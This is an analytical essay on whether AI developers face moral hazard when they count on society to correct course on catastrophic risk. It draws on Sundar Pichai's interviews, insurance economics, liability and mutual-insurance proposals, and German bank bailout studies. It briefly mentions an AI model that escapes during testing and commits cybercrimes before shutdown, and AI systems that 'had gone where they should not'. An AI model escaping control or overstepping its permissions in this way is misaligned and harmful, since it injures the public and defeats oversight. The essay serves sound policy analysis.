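# Moral hazard when AI developers count on society to correct course

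## What Sundar Pichai said, and the argument in it

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of the people who run them say publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. They are still optimistic, because they expect governments, the public and the industry to deal with the danger in time. Meanwhile, their companies keep competing to build stronger systems. One possible problem here is what economists call moral hazard, which means taking less care because you expect someone else to prevent the loss or bear it. Whether the term fits depends a good deal on what the optimists claim. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, has stated the claim unusually concisely.

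Google is a frontier developer, meaning it trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. So the risk Pichai talks about is one his own staff help to create.

### The answer on the Lex Fridman podcast

The podcaster Lex Fridman published a long interview with Pichai on 5 June 2025, according to PPC Land (2025), a news site for marketers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman asks Pichai for his "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Fridman explains it as the chance that AI at the level of human experts, and then AI far beyond them, destroys human civilisation. He puts his own figure at about 10%.

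Pichai gave no figure for the odds of extinction. A year later Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, was just as wary of giving a percentage, though Fortune (2026) reports that she does not put the odds at zero.

Pichai told Fridman that a leader who can align the incentives of a large organisation can achieve "pretty much anything", but that "it's very tough to organize all of humanity that way." If p(doom) turned out to be high, though, he expected that "all of humanity" would "at some point" align to prevent the catastrophe, and that the work against it would then go faster. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk, meaning that the worse the danger gets, the harder people work to reduce it. He said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because he had faith that humanity would rise to meet the moment.

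Pichai did not explain how alarm turns into action. Managers and pay align people inside a company, but his argument apparently relies on fear to align humanity as a whole, and he named no government, treaty or institution that would turn that fear into decisions. PPC Land, not Pichai, proposed a four-stage mechanism (alarm, then cooperation, then safety research, then lower risk) and cited precedents such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

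"Optimistic" and "pretty high" are consistent if they describe two different probabilities. The underlying risk is the chance of catastrophe if no correction comes, where a correction is action by governments, the public or the industry as a whole that reduces a recognised AI risk in time. The residual risk is the chance of catastrophe after accounting for the chance of a correction. Pichai did not define his terms, but the natural reading is that the danger is high if nobody reacts, and much lower because people will. People use p(doom) for both risks. Someone who says "10%" has presumably already allowed for what governments might do, so that figure is a residual risk. But the p(doom) that Pichai expects to frighten humanity into acting together must be the underlying risk.

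### One sentence in two versions

The official transcript prints Pichai's closing sentence twice, because Fridman also used the answer as a teaser at the top of the episode. In the interview itself, Pichai says that he is optimistic and then "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the teaser, the words "but that doesn't mean" come before "I think". Taken literally, the teaser version has Pichai denying that the risk is high.

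A person made the official transcript, which comes with a warning about possible errors. Two machine transcripts of the recording, Speak AI's *#471* and CEOInterviews.AI's *#471* (2026), both include the four words in the interview itself. Both also contain errors. Speak AI's software turned "p(doom)" into "freedom", and CEOInterviews.AI attributes several of Fridman's lines to Pichai. Different speech-recognition programs can also make the same mistakes. But both transcripts agree with the teaser, so most likely Pichai said the words and whoever prepared the official transcript left them out of the interview.

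When Pichai said "I'm optimistic, but that doesn't mean I think the risk is high", he probably started to say that his optimism did not mean the risk was low, then broke off and began again. Read literally, the remark is strange, because no listener would take optimism as a sign of high risk. He also went straight on to say "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", which makes sense only after an admission of something bad. Windows Central, which took the quotation from Axios, replaced the disputed words with an ellipsis, so its readers saw him admit the risk but did not see the confused wording.

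The right reading determines whether anyone can hold Pichai to the admission that the risk is high. If he made it, then the head of a frontier developer thinks the danger is grave, helps to produce it, and counts on humanity at large to contain it. If he denied that the risk is high, he made the much weaker claim that people would respond if it ever became high. The thermostat idea can be true or false on either reading, because he stated it as a conditional. The admission is the better supported reading, but a critic who relies entirely on the words "pretty high" is relying on a garbled sentence in live speech.

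### The same idea in 2023 and 2026

Pichai had held a similar view for at least two years. In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most advanced work for six months. That week Pichai appeared on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, and would not commit Google to the pause, as Mollman (2023) reported. When the hosts asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, he said there was a spectrum of possibilities. His reason for hope was that AI, like climate change, "affects everyone". He argued that nobody can make it safe alone, so people will over time come together to handle it responsibly.

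Kevin Roose, one of the hosts, immediately noted how odd it was for Pichai to tell people to be concerned while saying that their concern made him less concerned. Pichai replied that people get things wrong when they don't worry, and that seeing so many important people worry gave him hope. Fortune (2023) called the climate comparison "dangerously rose-tinted". Climate change is a mixed precedent, because a shared danger gives everyone a reason to want it solved but also a reason to hope that someone else will solve it.

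In 2023 Pichai pointed to existing concern as the source of pressure to act, but by 2025 he was relying on concern that would arrive "at some point" if the risk turned out to be high. The later argument is harder to check, because a lack of visible alignment among people today isn't evidence for or against it.

Pichai came closer to explaining how public fear could lead to correction when he returned to Hard Fork in May 2026. In CEOInterviews.AI's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), a machine transcript of that conversation, the hosts cite a New York Times poll in which about 16% of people called AI mostly good and about 35% mostly bad. Pichai saw something "healthy" in the public argument. He said democracies need citizens who make their preferences known, and "that's what causes action in society." The hosts also asked about recursive self-improvement, the point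 at which AI systems build better AI systems. He answered that a responsible laboratory close to that point would consult widely outside its own organization, and that all of them would have to "avoid race conditions". In the same half hour, he conceded that Google was "a bit behind" in some kinds of automated coding and described how hard his teams were working to catch up.

By September 2026 the industry was openly debating whether to slow down. The Tribune's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai outlines tech giant's AI efforts* reports that he contributed by sharing a company post about AI in health, weather forecasting, learning and economic opportunity. The post warned against "missed use", meaning a failure to apply AI where it would help, and left the risks for society to address by working together.

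The following month, just after Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its strongest model, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Pichai that many people had thought Google was content with cheaper, good-enough models. "Very wrong", Pichai replied. He said Google was "so committed to being at the frontier" and added, "We won't do it any other way." He also said that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue because the company reserves computing power for frontier development.

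Pichai gave three reasons for working at the frontier, and they had little to do with the fate of humanity. A company at the frontier sees new capabilities earlier, which helps it prepare. Some cloud customers insist on the best model. The best models will also be better at developing the next ones.

Kantrowitz then asked about safety, after recent incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI and Google had gone where they should not. Pichai admitted "clear gaps" in alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, and said it was "reasonable to be worried". In his view, the right response to a worry is to think early about what more one can do. He listed live monitoring of models, common industry standards, and independent evaluators modeled on financial auditors, and he expected regulation to play a part. He also said Google had spent somewhat longer on Argon than on earlier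 models because of what it could do.

This is much more concrete than faith in humanity, and it gives the industry some of the work. But the commitment to the frontier had no conditions.

### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in order, the answer of 2025 comes to this:

1. The underlying risk is high.
2. If the risk is high, humanity will at some point align against it.
3. An aligned humanity can solve the problem.
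4. So there is good reason for optimism, because the residual risk is low.

The reasoning is valid if "at some point" means "soon enough". Pichai gave no date for the alignment, but he told Fridman that he expected AI at the level of human experts slightly after 2030, and by May 2026 he thought it was closer than before. These estimates set a rough deadline for step 2, which he left out.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on that step. Write *r* for the underlying risk and *c* for the chance that a correction comes in time and works. The residual risk is then

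*r* × (1 − *c*).

If the underlying risk were 30%, a number invented for illustration, a 90% chance of correction would reduce it to 3%. A 50% chance would reduce it only to 15%, which few people would consider grounds for optimism.

In Pichai's argument, *c*, the chance of a successful correction, rises with *r*, the underlying risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the two are equal, so that a 10% risk has a 10% chance of provoking a successful correction. An underlying risk of 10% then leaves 9%. A risk of 90% also leaves 9%, because a correction is 90% likely. A risk of 50% leaves 25%. On this assumption a middling risk is the worst one to have, because it is large enough to kill people but not alarming enough to unite them. The remaining risk would be lower if the chance of correction rose more steeply, and Pichai's optimism amounts to a bet that it does. He is also betting that people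 see the risk accurately, since they react to the risk they perceive, which may be well below the actual risk.

Moral hazard is one of several possible objections to the argument. It applies to step 1, which treats the underlying risk as a fact about the technology. Developers partly determine that risk by how much care they take, meaning what they spend, delay or give up to make their own systems safer. If a developer takes less care because it expects society to correct course, its belief in step 2 increases the risk described in step 1.

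Critics can challenge step 2 in two ways. They can doubt that governments and the public will unite in time, given how both have responded to AI so far. They can also point to free riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. Humanity includes the frontier developers, and if each of them leaves the restraint to others, humanity will not align.

Displacement of responsibility, which means treating another party as answerable for the results of one's own conduct, is relevant to step 3. Humanity has no office or budget, so in practice solving the problem falls largely to governments. A developer who says that humanity can fix it may have handed over a job that was partly its own.

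It is possible, finally, to accept all four steps and still ask what the person who believes them ought to do about it.

### Forecast, reassurance, licence

How much these charges matter depends on what a speaker is using the argument for. Fridman asked Pichai for a forecast, and Pichai gave a vague one. An honest forecaster does nothing improper, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

The same words can also reassure people, which is a problem because the correction depends on alarm. If listeners relax when the head of Google says humanity will rise to the occasion, they have less reason to demand anything of anyone, and the correction may not happen. Roose's question in 2023 came close to raising this problem. Pichai has never told people to stop worrying, though. He told Fridman that the risks call for active thought and very hard work, and he has treated public anxiety as useful.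 It is unclear how far a chief executive's optimism undoes such advice.

A third use would be to argue that Google may carry on as it is because humanity will step in. Pichai did not state this. The reasons he gave Kantrowitz for keeping Google at the frontier, described above, did not include a coming correction. He has also accepted a separate argument for going ahead. Fridman suggested comparing the chance of doom with AI to the chance without it, since AI might rescue humanity from its other dangers, and Pichai agreed. That argument would support building AI even if nobody organised a correction.

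Anyone who accuses Pichai of using the argument as a licence is therefore inferring it from a pattern: he probably conceded a risk, he expects everyone to help avert it, and he is committed to the frontier with no stated limit. That pattern fits the accusation, but it would fit equally well if he thought that the benefits outweigh the danger, or that Google's withdrawal would change nothing. Treating his forecast as a licence also requires assuming that the correction can succeed without any change at Google. Pichai's answer makes that assumption hard to defend, because he spoke of all of humanity and had just said that a company is the part of it a leader can steer.

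## What moral hazard means, and whether it fits AI developers

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where the worry is that people with a policy lock their doors less carefully, whatever they tell the insurer. It fits AI developers if they take less care than they would if they expected no help. They could do that without saying they are counting on help, so the question isn't settled just because Pichai never said Google could take less care.

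### The idea in economics

The economist Kenneth Arrow began the modern analysis of the problem in a 1963 article on medical care. He wrote that an insured event should ideally be outside the insured person's control, but that in practice it never quite is. A house fire may be mostly bad luck, but carelessness makes one more likely, and arson is always possible. Arrow treated this as a practical limit on insurance, though he still called the general case for insurance "overwhelming".

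Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that full insurance may be a mistake. If a policy pays for everything, patients use more medical care, because other policyholders share the cost. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history by the health economics institute Penn LDI, quotes him calling this a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Arrow accepted the point. Despite its name, then, moral hazard does not imply bad character, and a decent executive can be subject to it.

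Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced the problem to the insurer's inability to see what precautions a client takes. An insurer who could see them could write a contract that penalized carelessness and fully covered all other losses. Otherwise the contract has to depend on results, and the best one available leaves the client with part of the loss, for instance through a deductible. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. With Holmstrom's numbers, an owner who sees only the running time gets half the effort he would get by watching the repairman work. Holmstrom also proved that any extra information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

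Moral hazard in this sense has three conditions:

1. The actor expects someone else to absorb a loss or prevent it.
2. That other party cannot fully observe or control how much care the actor takes.
3. The actor takes less care as a result.

AI developers at least partly meet the condition about observation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry so opaque that checking safety claims falls largely to the companies themselves, or to contractors who test the finished products.

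It is less clear that developers have anything like insurance, since no one has sold them a policy against a global catastrophe. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, distinguish moral hazard from other harms to third parties by the existence of a contract. A homeowner has a contract with the insurer, while a polluting factory has none with the city downstream. But they call even this limit "tenuous", because law and social norms can count as a contract that binds everyone. Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, do not require a contract and say moral hazard occurs whenever insurance, "explicit or implicit", affects the probability of the event it covers. Developers' belief that humanity will step in can work as implicit insurance. They expect humanity to prevent the loss, whereas an ordinary policy pays for it afterwards,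 but both can weaken the incentive to take care.

Companies can be careless for reasons other than moral hazard. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it, and it can arise without a rescuer. A factory may pollute a river because other people drink the water, whether or not anyone will clean it up. Adverse selection concerns what one side knows before a deal. A developer that privately knew its models were unusually dangerous might be the keenest to join an industry insurance pool, even if joining never changed its behaviour. A reckless developer would be careless whether or not it expected a rescue. A developer that misunderstands the danger may need better information more than better incentives.

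We can distinguish most of these cases from moral hazard by asking whether the developer would take more care if it knew that no correction was coming. If it wouldn't, its behaviour isn't moral hazard, however bad it is.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm can pay 3 units of money for safety measures that cut the chance of a disaster from 20% to 10%. A disaster would cost the firm 50 units and society as a whole 1,000, including the firm's 50. As before, *c* is the chance that a correction comes in time and works.

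The safety measures remove 10 percentage points of risk, and the firm benefits only in cases where society would have failed to avert the disaster. So care is worth

0.10 × 50 × (1 − *c*) = 5(1 − *c*)

to the firm. That exceeds the price of 3 only when *c* is below 0.4. For society the same care is worth 100(1 − *c*), which exceeds 3 until *c* reaches 0.97. Between those two values the firm skips precautions that society would want it to take.

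| Chance of correction (*c*) | Value of care to the firm | Does the firm take care? | Residual risk | Residual risk if the firm took care anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | Yes | 7% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | No | 10% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | No | 6% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | No | 2% | 1% |

Raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the residual risk from 7% to 10% instead of reducing it, because the firm stops paying for safety and the underlying risk doubles. Just above *c* = 0.4, the residual risk is almost 12%, higher than the 10% that would remain if nobody expected any correction.

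Correction can still lower the overall risk if it is dependable enough. When the chance of correction is 0.9, the remaining risk is only 2%, even though the firm has stopped taking care. So moral hazard does not by itself refute Pichai's optimism, but the chance of correction has to be high enough to make up for the care it discourages.

The firm decides how much care to take based on its estimate of *c*, the chance of correction, but the residual risk also depends on the true chance. If it estimates *c* at 0.5 and the truth is 0.3, it takes no care and the residual risk is 14%, twice what it would have been had the firm known the truth. A developer with too much faith in humanity takes less care because it counts on more insurance than it has.

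Suppose instead that the safety measures cost 10. They are worth at most 5 to the firm, so it does not buy them even at *c* = 0, although society would want them until *c* reached 0.9. This is an externality without moral hazard, because the firm exposes others to a large risk even when it has no prospect of a rescue.

The two firms may look the same from outside, since neither spends anything on safety, but they call for different remedies. If care costs 3, a believable refusal to rescue anyone would make the firm careful again. If care costs 10, the refusal would leave everybody with a 20% risk, and society would need a rule, a tax or a claim for damages to change the firm's behaviour.

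### The OpenAI backstop

In November 2025 the AI industry had a dispute about moral hazard in the ordinary financial sense. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the US government could "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quotes her describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) explains that taxpayers would be responsible if OpenAI defaulted, so lenders would offer the company better terms.

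That would have met the first condition literally. A government can attach terms to a loan guarantee, but it cannot check every judgement about chips or future demand. OpenAI and its lenders would have had less reason to ask whether a data centre was likely to pay for itself.

Friar withdrew the word within hours. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* quotes her as saying it had "muddied the point", which was that industrial capacity requires both the private sector and the government. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that the company had or wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*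 (2025) reports that administration officials then ruled out a backstop.

Despite the denials, Senator Elizabeth Warren said in *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* that she was concerned OpenAI was "laying the groundwork" for guarantees, and pointed to debts that might endanger the wider economy. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, thought the comparison with banks was wrong, because technology companies often fail and none is too big to fail.

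OpenAI got no guarantee, so the episode doesn't show that it borrowed or spent less carefully. But a denial doesn't entirely remove the expectation of help. As Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, and lenders know this.

Still, officials could refuse to bail out a developer, because the US has several frontier developers and the others can take over a bankrupt one's customers. A government cannot plausibly threaten to withhold help in a physical catastrophe, because it won't let an engineered virus spread to discipline a developer. The usual remedy for moral hazard is to leave part of the loss uninsured, but a government can't hold back part of a rescue when everyone's life is at stake.

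### Developers would die too

The main objection to accusing AI developers of moral hazard is that nobody insures them against the worst outcome. If AI kills everyone, their executives will die too and no one will compensate their shareholders, so the people in charge already have a strong reason to be careful.

This is true of insurance that pays out after a loss. But Pichai is counting on prevention, which would protect the people at Google along with everyone else. An executive who fears extinction has less reason to pay for safety if they expect humanity to prevent it.

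But shared fate does weaken the charge, and the worked example shows roughly how much. If care costs 3, the firm stops taking care when *c* reaches 1 − 30/*L*, where *L* is what the firm would lose in a disaster. A loss of 50 gives the threshold of 0.4, and a loss of 300 raises it to 0.9. If the firm felt all of society's loss as its own, the threshold would be 0.97, which is the level society wants, and the incentive problem would disappear. Real executives are somewhere in between. Their own deaths matter enormously to them but are a tiny part of the loss if everyone dies, and they also stand to gain money and prestige if the gamble succeeds.

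The developer would also survive most disasters. Trout counts any rare accident costing more than $100 million as catastrophic, and gives the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The developer would survive that, and other people would bear much of the cost. Trout expects efforts to prevent these smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. If they are, a developer that neglects smaller catastrophes also neglects the risk of extinction.

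Fear of death restrains only people who think death is likely enough to worry about, and estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the risk of catastrophe between 10% and 25%, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton now puts it above 50%.

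Competition may also favour the people who worry least. Trout compares the race to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. This is strictly overconfidence, which can exist without any hope of rescue, but it removes the restraint that the objection relies on. The belief that a rival will build the same system anyway also weakens that restraint, because a developer's caution would then do little for its own survival.

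### Damages that no company can pay

If the developer and the courts survive a disaster, the law can make the developer pay damages. The prospect of paying deters carelessness only up to the value of what the developer owns. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Once a company is bankrupt, it loses nothing more if the disaster gets worse, and the victims bear the remaining losses.

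Friedman considers this a central problem of frontier AI. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. He doubts that any AI company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it and that many start-ups plausibly could not, but he was unsure about OpenAI. His figures date from mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. OpenAI did not have that amount in cash, and he could not tell whether investors would put in more money after a disaster or pull out. A liability in the trillions would overwhelm even the largest of these companies.

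Friedman says judgment-proofness is moral hazard under another name, with the public paying for it. By the three conditions above, it is closer to an externality, since uncompensated victims are not rescuing anybody. It starts to become moral hazard once the company expects the government to step in. Trout calls this "charity hazard" and includes much more than bailouts. A government might send its own teams to contain a runaway system, pay relief to victims, or offer the industry cheap loans afterwards. Each of these would relieve the developer of costs it had caused.

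It is uncertain how often governments are so generous to a party that is clearly at fault. Trout briefly looked at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found little such charity, though the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency services.

He also argues that, to some extent, a company that expects a backlash cannot also expect a bailout, which matters a great deal for Pichai's argument. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned on the American nuclear industry, which lost profits and slowed its expansion. A developer that expects such a correction has good reason to be careful now, because the correction will hurt it too.

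Pichai did not say what kind of response he has in mind. Humanity might unite to help Google contain the danger, or to shut down Google's data centres. Only help would resemble insurance for Google. But even a shutdown leaves a problem if the developer puts off precautions until somebody forces it to take them.

### When relying on a rescuer makes sense

People often rely on others for protection, and often they are right to. A town is better off with one fire brigade than with a fire engine in every garage. In the worked example, society itself prefers the firm to skip its precautions when *c* is above 0.97, because they would cost more than they saved. Perhaps governments are better placed to handle catastrophic risk, and developers should focus on what they do best.

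According to Arnott and Stiglitz (1989), markets can produce efficient results even when people influence the events they insure against, so long as others can observe their precautions. Few people object, for example, to a factory relying on the fire brigade once it has passed inspection under the building code. This defence of relying on others is weaker for AI developers if they are as opaque as Kierans and colleagues say. Pichai has also never put a figure on the chance that society will correct course.

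So far the example has also treated the rescue as free. Suppose society spends 40 whenever it averts a disaster. Care halves the number of such emergencies, so at *c* = 1 it saves 4 on average and costs 3. Society would then want the firm to take care even if the rescue never failed. Society could bring this about by charging the firm for each rescue, which would make care worth at least 4 to the firm at every value of *c*.

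A division of labour should also give each job to whoever can do it most cheaply. Trout sees growing agreement among scholars that AI developers can reduce losses more cheaply than the people who use or operate their systems. That comparison does not include governments, but a developer controls a model's training and testing before anyone outside the company has seen it. Society can usefully add a second layer of protection, but that layer would need to be very good and very cheap to justify removing the developer's own.

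### Liability and insurance

Friedman's remedy is shared residual liability. If an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to how risky it was, based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue. The companies would then have a financial reason to watch one another.

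This could create moral hazard of its own, since a careless company could leave its competitors with the bill. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold: the others pay nothing until the company at fault has run out of money. He admits that waiting that long might be unwise if the bankrupt company was about to make a breakthrough in safety, or if less scrupulous owners might buy what was left. His alternatives include having the others pay earlier, as a loan that the company at fault would have to repay.

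If the 50 in the worked example is everything the firm owns, then under an exhaustion threshold it still loses only that 50 in a disaster, so its own calculation barely changes. Its competitors pay as much of the other 950 as they can, and most of the improvement has to come from the pressure they put on the firm. Friedman hopes the competitors would agree on safety practices and audits, and share tools for keeping models under control.

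The history of nuclear power gives some reason for doubt. Since 1975, American law has made nuclear operators share the excess costs of a major accident, but it collects the money only afterwards. Trout notes that the operators set up an effective body to police themselves, an institute that inspects plants, only after the Three Mile Island accident and after they had begun paying premiums in advance. The operators' jointly owned insurer requires them to belong to the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of self-regulation, helped by federal regulators who can revoke a licence.

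Trout therefore favours compulsory insurance with premiums paid up front. Moral hazard began as a problem in insurance, but an insurer loses money when its clients are careless, so it has reason to inspect them, charge the risky ones more and refuse the worst. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he states that it did not fund his research.

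For frontier AI, he recommends a narrow insurance mandate covering catastrophes, with cover provided by a specialised insurer or a mutual. He would not let a developer satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Existing policies would help little because they generally exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout on each claim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would start the new cover only after a developer had exhausted its own assets, which minimises moral hazard.

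*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes a not-for-profit mutual in which frontier developers insure each other, partly to reduce the moral hazard that government creates "by default." It is less favorable to catastrophe bonds, which would pass some of the risk to investors, because developers know much more about the danger than investors do.

All these schemes work through money, which may not be what drives the people in charge. Trout guesses that Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, liability will probably have a limited effect, and the hope of a financial rescue probably doesn't explain much of what developers do now.

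A private scheme can also cover only so much. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the actual harm. No commercial insurer can cover human extinction. For disasters that private insurers can't cover, Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums based on the risk they create and spend the money on safety. The premiums would work as a tax on risk, and developers would pay for the expected rescue in advance.

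## Whether people take less care when they expect a rescue

On balance, banks seem to take more risk when they expect a rescue, although one important result is in dispute. German banks have given economists the closest thing to an experiment, because some were much more likely than others to be bailed out, and some lost a government guarantee on a known date. Economists have also argued for fifty years about whether wearing seat belts makes people drive worse, but it hardly changes how ordinary people drive.

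### Banks that expected a bailout

A bank that receives a bailout was already in trouble, perhaps through carelessness and perhaps through bad luck, so comparing rescued banks with the rest reveals little about moral hazard. Researchers need to compare banks by how likely a rescue looked beforehand. Nobody records that likelihood, but Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, estimated it for all 3,517 German banks between 1995 and 2006.

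Dam and Koetter began with banks in distress, meaning that the authorities thought they would not survive without support, and worked out what made a bailout more likely. Bailouts were rarer around state elections, for example, and more common in states where other banks had recently received them. They used these patterns to predict how likely each bank, including the healthy ones, was to be bailed out if it got into trouble. Then they checked whether banks with a higher predicted chance of a bailout got into trouble more often. A state election is unlikely to change how recklessly a bank lends, so if those banks did get into trouble more often, the most likely reason is that they were counting on help.

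Each extra percentage point in the expected chance of a bailout raised a bank's chance of distress by 0.072 percentage points. The expected chance of a bailout was about 38% for a bank one standard deviation below the average and about 89% for a bank one standard deviation above it. Moving from 38% to 89% raised the chance of distress from 6.2% to 9.9%. In the journal version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), the rise is smaller, from 6.6% to 9.4%.

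The banks that took more risk were also the most likely to get a bailout, so more distress need not mean more failures. Multiplying the 2011 estimates by the chance of no bailout gives a rough idea of both effects. In the terms used earlier for AI, distress is the underlying risk, and distress without a bailout is the residual risk.

| Chance of bailout the bank expects | True chance of bailout | Chance of distress | Chance of distress without a bailout |
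|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 38% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| 89% | 89% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| 89% | 38% | 9.9% | 6.1% |

The second row supports Pichai's optimism. These banks behaved worse and still failed less often, though somebody had to pay for the extra bailouts. The third row describes a hypothetical bank that counts on a rescue much more than it should. It fails more often than a bank that never thought a rescue was likely.

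Dam and Koetter assume that banks correctly judge their chances of being rescued, which is plausible because German banks saw many rescues. In an average year, 8% of them were in distress, and about three in four of those received a bailout. AI developers have no comparable record of averted catastrophes to learn from, so their estimates could be far too high or far too low.

The study counts a bank as distressed only when it receives a bailout or has to merge with a healthier bank, so a region where bailouts were given more freely might have recorded more distress for that reason alone. Dam and Koetter therefore tried five other measures of risk. Four of them, including the share of bad loans, also worsened as bailouts became more likely, but the core capital ratio did not. The effect came mainly from small cooperative banks, which are very different from an AI developer like Alphabet. It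 did not appear among publicly incorporated banks, but these made up only 4% of the sample, too few to draw conclusions from.

The bailouts in the study usually came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, not from the government. That makes them a precedent for the proposed mutual in which AI developers would insure each other. The associations of savings and cooperative banks also audited their members. So an industry fund with inspectors did not eliminate moral hazard in Germany, though the banks might have been even more reckless without the audits.

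Dam and Koetter also tested whether Germany's financial regulator could weaken the link between expected bailouts and risk. Warnings had no measurable effect on it. Action against a bank's managers, such as limiting their responsibilities or appointing an officer to supervise them, cut the chance of distress by 0.62 percentage points. Fines cut it by 0.45 points, though that estimate is less certain. On most of the other measures of risk, fines still helped but action against managers did not. If AI developers respond as these banks did, a public letter of warning will do little to make a complacent developer more careful.

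### When Germany withdrew a guarantee

German governments guaranteed the debts of the country's savings banks until July 2001, when European rules on state aid forced Germany to give up the guarantee. Private banks had complained that it was an unfair subsidy. Because no banking crisis prompted the change, it works as a natural experiment on what banks do when they lose a rescuer.

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, followed 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks dropped many of their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's credit score, which the study calculated from business accounts, improved by 7.5%. The average loan shrank by 17.2%, and the remaining customers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest even though they were safer.

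Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 probably does not explain why the savings banks became more cautious, because 877 other German banks, which the change did not affect, became riskier over the same period. Among the savings banks, the ones that had taken the most risk under the guarantee improved the most. Moral hazard would produce this pattern, but so could the tendency of extreme results to drift back towards the average.

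Investors reacted too. In the weeks around the announcement, the extra interest that savings banks' bonds paid over risk-free bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while the figure for other banks barely changed. Gropp and colleagues conclude that lenders who could now lose money had begun to watch the banks more closely, which would partly explain why the banks grew more careful.

Two later studies of the same reform found the opposite. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) looked at the Landesbanken, large regional banks that belonged to the German states and the local savings banks. The Landesbanken lost the same guarantee, and after July 2001 they lent to riskier companies than other banks did, without charging more for the risk. Those that expected the sharpest fall in their credit ratings changed the most. The Landesbanken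 also moved heavily into the market for short-term debt backed by mortgages and other assets. By 2006, shortly before the financial crisis, seven of them sponsored 8.4% of that market worldwide.

Fischer and colleagues explain this with franchise value, the worth of a firm's future profits. A guarantee lets a bank borrow cheaply, which raises its profits and gives it more to lose by failing. When the guarantee ends, the bank has less to lose and more reason to gamble. Closer scrutiny from lenders might have counteracted this, but it came late because the Landesbanken could still issue guaranteed bonds during a four-year transition, and they issued as many as they could.

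Gropp and colleagues found that the savings banks took less risk after the reform, but Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found that they took more. They argue that the Landesbanken passed on their higher borrowing costs, and that savings banks whose value fell as a result took more risk. So the 7.5% improvement doesn't settle how much a guarantee reduces care, or even whether ending one makes a bank more or less careful.

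The disagreement matters for AI because people often assume that a developer would take more care if it stopped expecting a rescue. That is more likely for a company like Alphabet, which has large profits to protect, than for a start-up that is deep in debt and falling behind its competitors, because the start-up might decide it has nothing to lose.

The transition period before the Landesbanken lost their guarantee, when they sold guaranteed bonds while they could, suggests another risk. Pichai expects humanity to align against the danger "at some point", and a developer that believes him might expect strict limits to arrive then. It would have a reason to build as much as possible first. This isn't strictly moral hazard, since the developer would be rushing to beat the correction and might expect no protection from it, but the same belief would also lead it to take less care now. Fischer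 and colleagues advise governments not to allow long transitions when they end a guarantee.

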